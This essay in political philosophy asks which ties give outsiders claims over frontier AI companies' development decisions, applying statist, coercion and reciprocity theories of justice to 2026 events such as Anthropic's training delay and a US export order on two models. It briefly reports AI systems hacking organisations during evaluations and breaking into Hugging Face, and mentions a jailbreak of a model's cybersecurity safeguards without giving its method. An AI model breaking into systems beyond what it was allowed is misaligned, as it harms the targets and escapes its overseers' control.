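# Which relations give people outside an AI company a claim over its development decisions

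## Who can make a claim on an AI company's decisions

A small number of companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They also choose what to build next, how fast to build it and who may use it. Whether people outside the companies have any claim over those choices is a question for political philosophy, and part of an older argument about what people in different countries owe one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) traces the modern form of that argument to 1971, when the American philosopher John Rawls published *A Theory of Justice*.

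On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), pretraining, the initial stage of training, would move from November to January. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety work had not gone far enough by then. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) and set a 14-day wait before its researchers use a newly trained model to work on future ones.

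Very few people have power over an AI company's development decisions. Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through one special share, and public shareholders have the remaining 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed for five independent trustees, elects and removes a majority of the board. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust cannot dismiss CEO Dario Amodei directly and would have to act through the directors it elects. Employees other than the founders can vote on limited matters, and being a customer gives no vote.

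The results of these decisions affect many more people. Some have ties to the company, such as shareholders or users who wait longer for a better model, and others have no connection with it. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he listed loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among its risks. If he is right about both, a slower schedule deprives some patients of a treatment and protects other people from harm. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that Anthropic has warned of AI killing up to 8 billion people, roughly the world's population. Even someone who doubts a company's forecasts about its own product can accept that outsiders bear some of the results, because a few already have. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI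 model* lists several cases from 2026, including Anthropic's Claude hacking three organisations during evaluation runs and OpenAI's systems breaking into the AI startup Hugging Face.

A development decision is a company's choice to train, scale up, release, withhold, restrict or slow down a system. Holding back therefore counts as much as pressing ahead. When OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it did so, as Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported, because the model had failed OpenAI's internal tests against OpenAI's own standards. That was a development decision too, and an outsider might have objected to it from either side. An outsider is anyone who is not an owner, director or employee of the company that decides. (Someone who bought a single Anthropic share at the November flotation is not an outsider on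 this definition, although her vote will change nothing.)

### Claims and interests

A claim is something a person can demand because another party owes it to her, so ignoring it wrongs her. A claim and its corresponding duty are the same fact described from two sides. If Anthropic owes a supplier payment by Friday, the supplier has a claim to payment by Friday. The duty is owed to that supplier in particular, so Anthropic cannot discharge it by sending the same sum to a more deserving one. The supplier can also waive the debt, which a bystander cannot do.

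Having an interest that a company should take into account is weaker than having a claim on its decisions. Suppose that planners at a company add up the expected good and bad effects of a six-week delay, giving a patient who is waiting for a new drug the same weight as anyone else, and the total favours delay. If she has only an interest, the planners have treated her correctly and she is unlucky. If they had forgotten her, they would have made a mistake, perhaps a culpable one, but they would not have wronged her. Forgetting her does wrong her if she has a claim. Even if the company has a good reason to override that claim, it may still owe her something, such as an explanation or compensation.

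A duty to consider outsiders' interests is easy to confuse with a duty owed to outsiders. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the company's public purpose and "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". It does not follow from this alone that the directors owe this balancing to the people affected. Similarly, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the steps Anthropic has taken as "voluntary and unilateral". On the ordinary meaning of those words, Anthropic could have declined to take the steps without wronging anyone. Someone who thinks outsiders have a claim to care in development will reply that at least part of what Amodei offered was already owed to them.

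People can have a claim only against someone who could have acted otherwise, and Amodei concedes that AI developers could. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, and holds that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it.

### Ground, holder and entitlement

A common argument is that AI will change everyone's life, so everyone should get a vote on it. The ground of this claim, meaning the fact that explains why a person has it, is that the decision affects her. The holders of the claim are everyone, and the entitlement is a vote. Each of these steps needs its own defence. A critic could agree that being affected grounds a claim, and that AI affects everyone, but still think the claim is only to protection from harm. The all-affected principle, the view that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence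 it, is one attempt to justify the whole argument.

People also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a company owes nothing to anyone who shouldn't get a vote on its decisions. It would be odd for a villager who has never heard of Anthropic to vote on its training schedule, but Anthropic may still owe the villager something else.

Distinguishing a claim's ground from its holder matters because one person can have several claims with different grounds. A customer who pays for access to a model has a contractual claim to that service. She may also have a claim that the company not help a stranger poison her, which does not depend on her subscription.

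As for the entitlements, one can rank them from weak to strong, roughly by how much of the decision each takes out of the company's hands. Take the choice that Anthropic faces in January, whether to begin training or wait longer:

1. Not being harmed. Anthropic may choose as it likes, provided the choice does not injure the person with the claim.
2. Being given reasons. Anthropic must explain the choice in terms she can assess. It need not change its mind.
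3. Consultation. Anthropic must ask her beforehand and take her answer seriously, and may then go against it.
4. Redress. If the choice harms her, she can take a complaint to someone with the power to investigate it and to order repair or compensation.
5. A share of the benefits. Some of what the model yields, whether money, cheap access or medicines, goes to her as of right.
6. A vote. Her answer helps to determine the outcome alongside other people's, and she may lose.
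7. A veto. Training cannot begin without her consent.

The order of this list is rough. A share of the benefits could cost a company far more than a vote that it expects to win, though it leaves the managers in charge. The duty not to harm anyone, at the bottom of the list, could also be very demanding. If "harm" includes exposure to any risk at all, this duty would probably stop a company from training a frontier model, and each person on Earth would hold something close to a veto. It is also unclear what a veto would cover, because delaying training is a decision too. Suppose Anthropic planned to start training in January, and both someone afraid of losing control of AI and a patient waiting for a drug held vetoes. The first would block the start of training and the patient would block any further delay, so the company could neither train nor wait.

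### Justice with and without ties

Much of the disagreement about grounds turns on ties. A tie is an economic, political or institutional relation that holds between two parties before the decision in question: a job, a contract, citizenship of the same state. The word "before" is doing some work here. If a decision could create its own ties, then everyone whom Anthropic's delay affects would be tied to Anthropic by the delay, and there would be no difference between having a tie and being affected. (Whether living under a company's risks for years might still amount to a tie is a harder question, and philosophers can reasonably differ on it.)

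On a relational account of justice, some demands hold only between people who stand in a particular relation, whereas on a non-relational account, demands of justice hold between people simply because they are people.

Many relational accounts build on Rawls's idea of the basic structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the major social institutions and the ways they set the rules of association and divide the advantages of cooperation. It includes the constitution, the courts, and the law of property and contract. The philosopher Samuel Freeman takes it to cover nearly the entire legal system. People do not choose the basic structure they are born into, and it strongly affects what they can earn and become. Rawls therefore set it a demanding test, the difference principle, which holds that inequalities in income and similar goods are just only if they benefit the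 worst-off. He applied the principle within a single state, but not between states or to private associations such as churches and universities.

Under Rawls's definition of the basic structure, an AI company seems at first to belong with churches and universities, while the company law that lets seven founders outvote everyone else is part of that structure. If so, outsiders should take their complaints to lawmakers, not to the company. This classification is less convincing for a company whose systems a whole economy depends on, and the definition does not settle that case.

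Relational theorists disagree about which institutions matter. Some require a shared legal system with the power to coerce, while others think economic cooperation across borders is enough. The encyclopedia illustrates their common ground with the lost city of Atlantis. If Atlantis rose from the sea tomorrow, its people would have taken part in no institutions with anyone else, so both camps would deny that the rest of the world owed them an equal share of anything. There would still be limits on how others could treat them. Thomas Nagel, who holds one of the strictest versions of the view, confines justice to the state but accepts that people everywhere must prevent starvation, assault and murder where they can. Such duties are duties of humanity, the minimal duties that everyone owes to everyone. Relational theorists would therefore probably place whatever strangers can demand near the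 bottom of the ranking above.

Simon Caney, who defends a non-relational account, imagines two societies that know of each other but have no contact, one rich and one very poor. A person in the rich society receives more than a person in the poor one who has the same abilities and needs, and Caney can find nothing about her that entitles her to it. The encyclopedia returns to the Atlantis example to object to this view. In this version, the world has become perfectly just when the Atlanteans surface, each with a small quantity of diamonds that makes them richer than the average person. Caney's sort of egalitarian has to say that the Atlanteans must share the diamonds, and that a just world became unjust when people learned of them. Many philosophers find this hard to believe.

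These examples concern shares of wealth. A say over a decision is a different sort of good, so arguments about wealth do not automatically apply to it. A person could think it acceptable for strangers to be unequally rich and still think that no stranger may risk her life without being accountable to her.

### Other uses of "relational"

Two other ideas are also called "relational". One is relational equality, the ideal of people living together as equals, with nobody treated as an inferior. Carter (2025), in *On the Quality of Relational Justice*, traces it to late 20th-century philosophers, including Elizabeth Anderson and Iris Marion Young, who complained that egalitarians had become preoccupied with the distribution of goods and were neglecting status, power and respect. This ideal describes what equality consists in but leaves open who should be equal to whom, so one could want it only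 among fellow citizens or among all people.

Carter distinguishes this ideal from a relational view of justice, which holds that a society is just when its members meet the demands that others can reasonably make on them. How far such demands reach depends on what counts as a social relation. Carter asks whether living people are engaged in a social process when they conserve resources for people not yet born. Theorists who think of society as a contract tend to include only relations within the basic structure of society. Care ethicists include more, since they start from infants' dependence on their caregivers, which comes before any contract.

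Relational morality is the idea that moral duties are owed to someone, so a wrong has a victim with her own complaint. The definition of a claim above relies on this idea, but accepting it does not commit anyone to a relational account of justice. One can still hold that a company owes something to a particular stranger it has never had any tie to, and that it would wrong him by withholding what it owes.

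### Five people

The following people are invented. All are outsiders to a US frontier company such as Anthropic, and they differ in their ties to it.

- A US citizen who uses no AI products. She buys nothing from the company and has never worked for it. She does live under the same government, and can vote for the legislators who could regulate it.
- A data labeller in Nairobi. She checks and labels the examples from which the company's models learn, but a contractor employs her, so she has no contract with the company and may not know which model her work goes into.
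- The owner of a software firm in Lyon. Her product runs on the company's model. She pays for access and has a contract, and if the company restricts the model or withdraws it she may have nothing to sell. She has no vote in the country whose law governs the company. Whether her position amounts to domination, meaning subjection to a power that can interfere with her choices unchecked, is open to argument.
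- A farmer in Chad who has no dealings with any AI company. He sells it nothing, buys nothing from it and shares no government with it. A disease that someone designed with a model's help could reach his village all the same, and so could a cure.
- A person who will be born in 2090. Nobody can consult this person or ask for consent, and no contract or election in 2026 can include them. The institutions they grow up under may nonetheless owe a good deal to what a few companies decide now.

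## Shared government: claims among people under one state

Of the five people just described, only the US citizen who uses no AI products clearly shares a government with the company. Under some relational accounts, this gives her a claim that the data labeller in Nairobi, the software owner in Lyon and the farmer in Chad lack, although the labeller and the software owner have much more to do with the company than she does. Laura Valentini, in *Coercion and (Global) Justice*, calls defenders of this position statists. They hold that inequality between fellow citizens can be unjust, but that across borders people should worry only about absolute deprivation, such as hunger.

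Michael Blake gave one argument for this position in 2001 and Thomas Nagel gave another in 2005. Both start from the fact that states coerce people, but they disagree about why it matters. (Other statists leave coercion out of it: Andrea Sangiovanni, for instance, appeals to reciprocity among people who cooperate.)

### Blake on justifying coercion

Blake's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Every person has an equal claim to lead an autonomous life, meaning that she can form her own plans and pursue them.
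2. Coercion takes some of that autonomy away. Blake describes it as an intentional act designed to replace one person's choice with another's.
3. A state coerces everyone who lives under its laws. It punishes crimes, and it also collects taxes, enforces contracts and decides who owns what.
4. Abolishing the state would not help, because nobody could plan a life without settled rules that someone enforces.
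5. The state may therefore go on coercing people only if it can justify its laws to each of them, including those who do worst under them.
6. Those laws help to determine how much each person has. To justify them to someone with little, the state must explain why she has less than others. Showing that she can get by is not enough.
7. No legal system coerces people in different countries in this comprehensive way, so nobody owes a foreigner an explanation of why she has less.

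On this argument, comparing shares matters because one body of law sets them all. American law protects Anthropic's ownership of its models and stops an American with modest savings from taking any of that wealth, so she can ask why the law leaves her with so much less. The farmer in Chad has less than she does, but American law does not govern his daily life.

Blake argues that a state coerces its citizens in ways it does not coerce others, and that this coercion needs a special defence. He does not claim that a state may care more about its citizens. Since everyone has a claim to autonomy, including foreigners, he holds that severe poverty abroad is still a moral concern, but that differences in wealth between countries are not.

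### Nagel on acting in people's name

In *El problema de la justicia global*, the Spanish translation of his 2005 article, Nagel (2015) starts from an argument by Thomas Hobbes. Just institutions need a very large number of people to follow the same rules for a long time. A person who wants to live justly has little guidance on how to do so alone, and a few people who break the rules can ruin the arrangement for everyone. Only a central authority with a monopoly of force can assure each person that the others will comply. Nagel concludes that full standards of justice apply only under a sovereign, though he does not think coercion alone is enough to make them apply.

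Someone who holds what Nagel calls the cosmopolitan conception, that people owe fairness to everyone in the world, could accept all of this and regret that there is no world government. On the political conception, which he thinks is probably right, there is nothing to regret, because nobody has a duty to enter into relations of justice with more people. Similarly, nobody has a duty to marry and have children, though people who do so acquire obligations.

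To defend the political conception, Nagel has to explain why accidents of birth matter inside a state and not outside it. Rawls objected to a social system in which a child's prospects depend on her parents' wealth. Nagel admits that being born in Chad rather than France is just as much an accident. He also admits that the size of the effect cannot explain the difference, because one country's decisions can change lives in another.

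Nagel argues that a state involves its members' wills. It expects them to obey its laws and accept its authority even when they disagree, and it acts in their name. Members are therefore subjects of the system and, in a sense, its joint authors, so they share responsibility for the inequalities it produces. Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018) quotes his conclusion that "we therefore have standing to ask why we should accept them".

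Nagel contrasts this with immigration law. A country's immigration rules can transform the lives of people elsewhere, but it does not make them in foreigners' names or ask foreigners to uphold them. It therefore need not give foreigners' interests equal weight and must respect only their pre-political rights, which people hold before they belong to any state. These include the right to bodily integrity and freedom of speech and religion.

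People also owe foreigners duties of humanity. These depend on how badly off someone is in absolute terms, so if even the poorest countries reached a decent minimum, there would be no general demand for redistribution under the political conception. Nagel notes that this view is very convenient for people in rich countries, but that this doesn't make it false.

### Rawls on relations between peoples

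Rawls took up the international question in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). Its principles govern the conduct of peoples, which are organised political communities with their own territory and government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, peoples must respect one another's independence, keep treaties, honour human rights and fight only in self-defence. They must also assist peoples whose circumstances prevent them from having a just or decent government. The principles include nothing like the difference principle, so one decent society may remain much richer than another.

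Inequality can still be unjust on Rawls's view if it undermines relations between peoples, for instance if one people becomes so strong that another cannot negotiate a treaty with it as an equal. A government that controls access to the best AI models may have that kind of advantage. The complaint would then belong to France as a people, and the software owner in Lyon would benefit from it only indirectly.

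### What follows for an AI company

On the statist view, a US citizen has a claim on an American AI company through the state. American law charters the company, enforces its contracts and protects its property. Congress could tax its profits or regulate how it trains models. The citizen can therefore demand rules for AI companies that the state can justify to her, whether or not she ever uses their products. If AI makes a few owners extremely rich, she can ask for a share of the gains through taxes and public spending. She can also vote for the legislators who write the rules.

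None of this gives her a vote on whether Anthropic begins training in January. Since Rawls's principles do not govern private associations, she probably has no further egalitarian complaint against a company that follows fair rules. If Congress passes no rules, her complaint is mainly against Congress.

The labeller in Nairobi can make the same sort of demand of Kenya, which can regulate the contractor that employs her but has much less control over the American company at the other end of the supply chain. The owner in Lyon can make it of France and, through France, of the European Union. The person born in 2090 will live under some state's laws, but no state coerces them yet.

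Foreigners can hold the US company and the US government only to duties of humanity, but with this technology those duties could demand a lot. Suppose a company carelessly releases a model that helps someone spread a lethal disease in Chad. The company would have played a part in violating the farmer's right to bodily integrity, and he doesn't need to share a government with it to complain. This claim not to be harmed could restrict the January decision far more than the US citizen's vote does. He may also have a claim to help if he is dying of a disease that a cheap drug would cure, since Nagel counts early death from preventable illness among the conditions that call for aid. But he cannot complain that Americans took all the profits, or that they had a better model two years before he did.

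### Does justice wait for a state?

No world authority governs frontier AI. A statist concludes from this that the farmer has no claim to equal treatment, but it could equally be a reason to create an authority. Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, distinguishes three ways in which justice might require shared institutions. They might be an existence condition, without which no demands of justice arise; a constitutive condition, meaning that having them is part of what justice demands; or an instrumental condition, a means of meeting demands that people already have. The absence of shared institutions cancels the demands only in the first case.

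Nagel's argument from Hobbes seems to establish only that institutions are a means. It explains why people cannot achieve justice without a sovereign, which a cosmopolitan can accept. To show that foreigners have no claim to equal treatment in the first place, Nagel needs the argument about acting in people's name. (Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel, among others, reject the choice between a full state and bare humanitarian duties.)

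A. J. Julius attacked that argument in 2006. If a state owes its subjects egalitarian justice because it claims to act for them, a ruler could escape the obligation by saying openly that he rules for his own benefit, and his subjects would then have less to complain about than the citizens of a democracy. Abizadeh calls the principle "perverse". The class notes from Pomona College record a similar worry, that Nagel's case for equality might be weaker in a monarchy than in a democracy. Valentini objects to Nagel's use of the same principle to argue that border controls don't have to be justified to foreigners. She points out that a highwayman who demands money at gunpoint doesn't pretend to act in his victim's name, but he still has to justify what he does.

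A defender of Nagel has two replies. The first is to read "in their name" broadly. Even a colonial governor usually expects people to treat his laws as binding, not merely to give in to force. He thereby asks for their acceptance and owes them a justification, whether or not he lets them vote. The second reply is that a ruler who relies on force alone violates his subjects' basic rights, which is wrong even if he is open about it.

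Both replies help, but they have a strange result. Suppose the openly selfish ruler feeds everyone adequately and keeps the rest of the country's wealth. His subjects could complain that he rules them by force, but not that their shares are unequal, until he claimed to represent them. It is hard to see why that claim should matter. If Julius is right, an AI company also cannot settle what it owes people by pointing out that it never claimed to act for them.

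Blake's version avoids this problem because, on his view, a ruler who coerces people owes them a justification, whatever the ruler claims. But if coercion creates this duty, Blake has to explain why coercing foreigners does not create it too.

### Borders

States coerce foreigners most visibly at their borders. Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, argues that a state's laws are democratically legitimate only if the people subject to them have a right to take part in making them. This is close to the all-subjected principle, the view that everyone bound by a rule should have a say in making it. Border laws threaten foreigners with force, so on this argument foreigners should have a say in them. Because the argument is about political participation rather than shares of wealth, it is more relevant to decisions about AI than much of the debate over global justice.

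Abizadeh argues that a state can coerce someone by threatening force, even if it never uses it. Canadian law threatens murderers with life imprisonment, and it coerces someone who refrains from murder because of that threat, even though she never goes to prison. In the same way, a state coerces a migrant who stays at home because guards would stop her.

David Miller replied that preventing a person from doing one thing is not the same as compelling her to do another. As Abizadeh reports the reply, a law that makes someone pay tax needs a democratic justification to her because it leaves her no other option, but a law that only forbids something does not need one, provided she still has an adequate range of worthwhile options. Keeping a migrant out of one country leaves her the rest of the world. In Miller's example, Jane tells Peter that she won't have dinner with him if he chooses a particular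 Thai restaurant but will go anywhere else, which rules out one option without coercing him.

Abizadeh answers by changing the example so that Jane credibly threatens to kill Peter or lock him up if he goes to the Thai restaurant. Peter can still eat anywhere else, but she has obviously coerced him. Abizadeh adds that much of the law consists of prohibitions, including the law of murder and most of the law of property. If prohibitions needed no democratic justification, a government could impose much of its law on its own citizens without any.

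The revised example seems to show that having other options doesn't make a threat of force harmless, but it doesn't show that Peter should get a vote. Abizadeh's principle would apparently give anyone who might visit Canada a say in its murder law, and many people will think that goes too far. A statist can accept that borders coerce foreigners and maintain that this coercion needs a different and less demanding justification than the coercion of citizens. Valentini reports that Blake and Nagel take roughly this position. It is reasonable, but it concedes that a state owes foreigners an explanation of its border policy as well as help when they are starving.

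### A wider account of coercion

Valentini thinks the whole dispute relies on too narrow an idea of coercion. On that idea, one agent coerces another by intentionally using a command backed by a threat to force her to do or not do something. A person can lose her freedom in other ways, for instance if a thief secretly takes everything she owns. Valentini sees no reason why only the threat should need justifying, and she accuses Blake and Nagel of "a fetishism of state coercion".

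She proposes two broader definitions. In interactional coercion, an agent foreseeably and avoidably places non-trivial constraints on someone's freedom, compared with what that person would have had without the intervention. A chief executive who fires half his staff coerces them in this sense. He may have an excellent reason, such as saving the company from bankruptcy, but he has to be able to give it.

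In systemic coercion, a system of rules that many people uphold constrains people, even if no one intends the result. For example, governments competing for investment pressure one another into cutting taxes on capital, which makes it harder for each to pay for a just society at home. Everyone who supports the rules shares responsibility for their effects. Valentini thinks that the state is often the remedy for this kind of coercion, and that it is therefore a mistake to treat the state as the only source of demands of justice.

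Competition between AI companies may work in a similar way. If each company shortens its safety tests because it expects its rivals to do so, people in every country face more risk, though no company has threatened them. On Valentini's account, the rules that allow this competition would have to be justified to people in Lyon and Chad as well as in the United States.

Under her definition of interactional coercion, withdrawing a model also differs from never releasing it. If Anthropic withdraws a model on which the owner in Lyon has built her business, she has fewer options than if it had left things alone, whereas never offering her the model would have taken nothing from her. For the same reason, firing an employee is coercive and not hiring a stranger usually isn't.

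A statist can object that Valentini's account is no longer a theory of coercion. Abizadeh separates theories of justice that appeal to coercion from theories that appeal to an institution's profound and pervasive impact on people's lives, and Valentini's seems to be at least partly of the second kind. It also counts almost any set of rules as coercive, because almost any set leaves somebody less free than some alternative would. Valentini accepts that, in her sense, even a democracy coerces a would-be dictator. She replies that calling a system coercive means only that someone has to justify it, not that it is wrong.

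The reply works, but it supports only a modest conclusion. If a company or a government has coerced a foreigner in Valentini's sense, it needs a justification that respects the foreigner's freedom. The coercion alone does not show that the justification fails, or that the foreigner should have a vote. Valentini also does not think that solving a problem of global justice requires a world government. Fairer negotiations or a specialised international regulator might be enough.

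### The export order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government used nationality to decide who could use an American company's best models. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*, reported that the department had used its export-control powers to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees.

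Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran on the same model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, while Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to a smaller group. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials told the company that they had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards and using the cybersecurity abilities they restrict. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and could probably draw similar abilities out of other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such order. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory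 process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) explains that the company could not verify users' nationality inside shared cloud systems. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

The EU then held talks with the White House over access, and the British government asked the US government for an exemption but was told there was "zero chance". Days before the order, Anthropic had been discussing access to Mythos with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Amodei met President Trump at the G7 summit in France, and Trump later said he no longer considered the company a national security threat. On 25 June, The Next Web still treated it as an open question whether European access would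 be restored, and on what conditions.

The order did not draw the line where Blake does. A French engineer who lives in San Francisco obeys American law, pays American taxes and would go to an American prison if she committed a crime there. Blake's argument covers everyone subject to the state's coercion, so the government would owe her an explanation of why it treated her worse than her American colleagues. Her position is less clear on Nagel's view. The United States expects her to uphold its laws, but she cannot vote, and whether it makes those laws in her name depends on how broadly one reads "in her name".

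### Coercing a foreigner or withholding a service

Suppose that the Lyon firm's product ran on Fable 5 and stopped working that Friday. On the narrow account of coercion, the US government coerced Anthropic, because it gave Anthropic an order backed by legal penalties. It gave no order to the firm's owner in Lyon, who lost a service because her supplier obeyed the law.

Abizadeh's argument about borders does not obviously support her claim either. A border guard is prepared to use physical force against a migrant, but nobody was going to use force against a business owner in Lyon. If American law also threatened to punish her for bypassing the block, her position would be much closer to the migrant's. Miller would add that she still had Opus 4.8 and other companies' models. That matters less if her product needed abilities that only Fable 5 had.

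If this is right and the order only withheld a service, a statist can answer that losing a software business is serious but is not starvation, and that the US government owes her no account of its export policy. She may have a claim under her contract with Anthropic. Otherwise she has to rely on France and the EU to bargain for her, which is roughly how Rawls thought peoples should deal with one another. The refusal Britain received suggests that such bargaining may achieve little, even for a close ally.

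An American who owns an identical firm in Ohio lost the same model on the same evening as the Frenchwoman, because of the same order. On Nagel's view, the American can demand that the US government justify the loss, because it acts in her name and expects her support, but the Frenchwoman cannot. A statist will say that citizenship justifies this difference. But the order's stated purpose was to exclude people like the Frenchwoman, and the American was cut off only because Anthropic could not tell its customers apart. It seems odd that the government owes an explanation to the American but not to the person it meant to exclude.

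Valentini's account implies the opposite. The US government foresaw that its order would cut off foreign firms' access, and it could have avoided this. The loss was not trivial for the Lyon firm, which depended on the model, and Anthropic would have kept serving the firm without the order. The government therefore coerced the firm's owner, although it never addressed her, and it owes her a justification.

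The government may have had a reason she could accept for shutting the model down for a while, because a flaw that lets strangers use it to break into computer systems threatens people everywhere, including in France. That danger does not explain why the government singled out foreigners, since an American could use the same jailbreak. On this account she can demand a reason for that distinction, and for leaving GPT-5.5 alone if Anthropic was right about it. If the government has good answers, she has no further claim to the model. Even if it has none, it does not follow that she should have a vote on American export controls.

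## Economic ties: workers, customers and people whose data were used

A data labeller in Nairobi does some of the work that makes an American company's models usable, though she has no vote in the United States and American law governs very little of her life. Some philosophers think her work matters more than her nationality, because people who produce something together owe one another fair terms wherever they live.

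Suppose two neighbours dig a well and one of them then takes nine-tenths of the water. The other can complain even if she has plenty to drink, because she did half the digging. A thirsty traveller may also have a claim to some of the water, but it is a claim to be helped, and it ends when he has drunk enough.

### From a shared economy to shared justice

In 1979 the American political theorist Charles Beitz argued that the whole world economy resembles the well. Rawls had applied his principles to a society's basic structure because its institutions divide up what people produce by cooperating. Beitz pointed out that international trade also has institutions that divide up the gains and set the terms on which firms and governments deal with one another. He reasoned that obligations cannot end at borders if cooperation extends across them.

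Rawls had also asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Beitz concluded that they should not know their nationality either. Since any of them might turn out to be among the poorest people in the world, they would choose the difference principle for the whole world. (Beitz later stopped resting his case on cooperation.)

AI seems to fit his premise. Deloitte cites research from the Oxford Internet Institute, which found that only 34 countries host any public computing capacity for AI and that most of them rely on chips or cloud services controlled by a few foreign companies or governments. According to the same research, American and Chinese companies manage 90% of the world's AI computing.

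Brian Barry objected in 1982 that trade is not the kind of cooperation that creates duties of fair play, even though free exchange presumably benefits both sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his examples. The Beaker Folk of prehistoric Europe exchanged pottery and weapons with other peoples, but nobody would say that they formed a single enterprise with their trading partners, and the spice trade did not unite East and West.

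His objection is strong when applied to simple purchases. If the software owner in Lyon pays Anthropic a monthly fee and the model does what the contract promises, neither the owner nor Anthropic obviously owes the other anything more. The objection is weaker when applied to the rules surrounding the purchase, such as patent and copyright law, which traders do not negotiate deal by deal and cannot easily avoid.

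Darrell Moellendorf uses this difference in his account. He argues that duties of social justice arise in an association that is fairly strong, largely non-voluntary, responsible for much of the background to people's public lives, and subject to norms that people can change. A Bronze Age pottery trade would probably fail this test. Moellendorf thinks the modern world economy passes it, though he holds that it creates duties of reciprocity and not the full equality that citizens owe one another. The encyclopedia entry suggests that coercion may be the real source of these duties, since the association is non-voluntary because anyone who left it would be ruined. It adds that if a trade body forces a harmful policy on a poor country, the obvious remedy is for the body to stop, which does not require equalising incomes.

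### Who keeps the state running

Andrea Sangiovanni agrees with Beitz that equality depends on reciprocity, but in 2007 he gave a narrower account of who owes it to whom. He argues that people cannot make plans or earn a living without protection from attack and a stable system of property. A state can provide these goods only because its residents pay taxes and obey the law. Residents therefore owe one another a fair return, including an egalitarian share of what the system makes possible.

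On Sangiovanni's view, the US citizen who uses no AI products has a fairly strong claim, because she helps to pay for the courts that Anthropic needs in order to own a model. The French engineer in San Francisco helps to pay for them too. Her claim was unclear on Nagel's account because she cannot vote, but Sangiovanni can easily include her because he bases claims on contribution. The labeller in Nairobi helps to sustain the Kenyan state instead, so she is not entitled to the egalitarian share that Americans can demand, even if she has worked on the company's model for years.

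Sangiovanni allows for duties across borders, but only over the public goods that the global system itself produces. Heaney (2016), in *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism*, accepts his moral claim that people who support the conditions of production are owed a fair return, but rejects his factual claim that this support comes mainly from within the state. The factual claim looks doubtful for frontier AI. An American data centre runs on chips whose parts come from several countries, and foreign courts and police protect the firms that make them, so it is not clear why only Americans would be owed a return.

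Basing obligations on contribution also raises a difficulty within a single country. A citizen with a severe disability may never pay tax or hold a job, and it would be strange if fellow citizens owed him less for that reason. Sangiovanni can count obeying the law as a contribution, but then contributing is little more than living in a place.

### Fairness within trade

Aaron James's *Fairness in Practice* (2012) avoids Barry's objection by starting from the practice of trade, so it does not need to show that trading partners form a society. In James's account, countries rely on one another's markets and open their own so that all of them become richer. Because mutual gain is the point of the practice, a country that takes part can object if the rules give it an unfair share.

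He derives three principles. Trading countries must protect people from the harms of trade, so that nobody has worse prospects than if their country had not traded. Countries must share the gains equally, after adjusting for differences such as population and resources, unless an unequal division favours poor countries. Within each country, people should also share the gains equally unless there is a special reason not to. The principles cover only the gains from trade, so a country may keep whatever it would have produced alone.

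James's principles are mostly about what governments owe. The owner in Lyon could appeal to them if trade rules were unfair to France, but they would not determine when Anthropic should train a model.

Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, applies James's theory to AI in his essay *Silicon Borders* (The Cairo Review, Spring/Summer 2025). By "silicon borders" he means a dominant country's restrictions on trade in AI infrastructure (chips and data centres, training data, models, and the cloud services through which people use them). Building a model is very expensive (GPT-4 cost OpenAI over $100 million, including research and staff), but serving one more user costs almost nothing. A few companies therefore tend to dominate the market, and whichever government controls those companies gains power over everyone else.

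The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A later Biden administration rule limited exports to all but 18 countries, until the Trump administration rescinded it. Himmelreich thinks controlling cloud access is more effective than controlling chips, because smugglers can move chips and nobody can recall them, while a company can cut off a cloud customer at once. The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a year later worked this way.

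Himmelreich gives three arguments that such restrictions on AI are unjust. The first uses James's principle that trade must offer fair gains to everyone who takes part. James's example is the World Trade Organization's rules on intellectual property, which are fair between rich countries but deprive poor ones of a fair chance to gain. Himmelreich argues that restrictions on AI may disadvantage developing countries in a similar way, even if their target is China. The second argument, from coercion, follows Valentini. The third draws on Beitz and holds that AI infrastructure is becoming as necessary to economic life as energy or water, and that a shared economy must distribute such a resource fairly.

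The analogy with natural resources is the weakest of these. Nobody made the oil under Saudi Arabia, so nobody can claim it as its maker, but a company that spends $100 million on a model can make that claim. Himmelreich acknowledges that people build AI infrastructure, but he bases his argument on how much others need it. That need may justify cheaper access, but it does not cancel the builder's claim unless other people also helped build the model.

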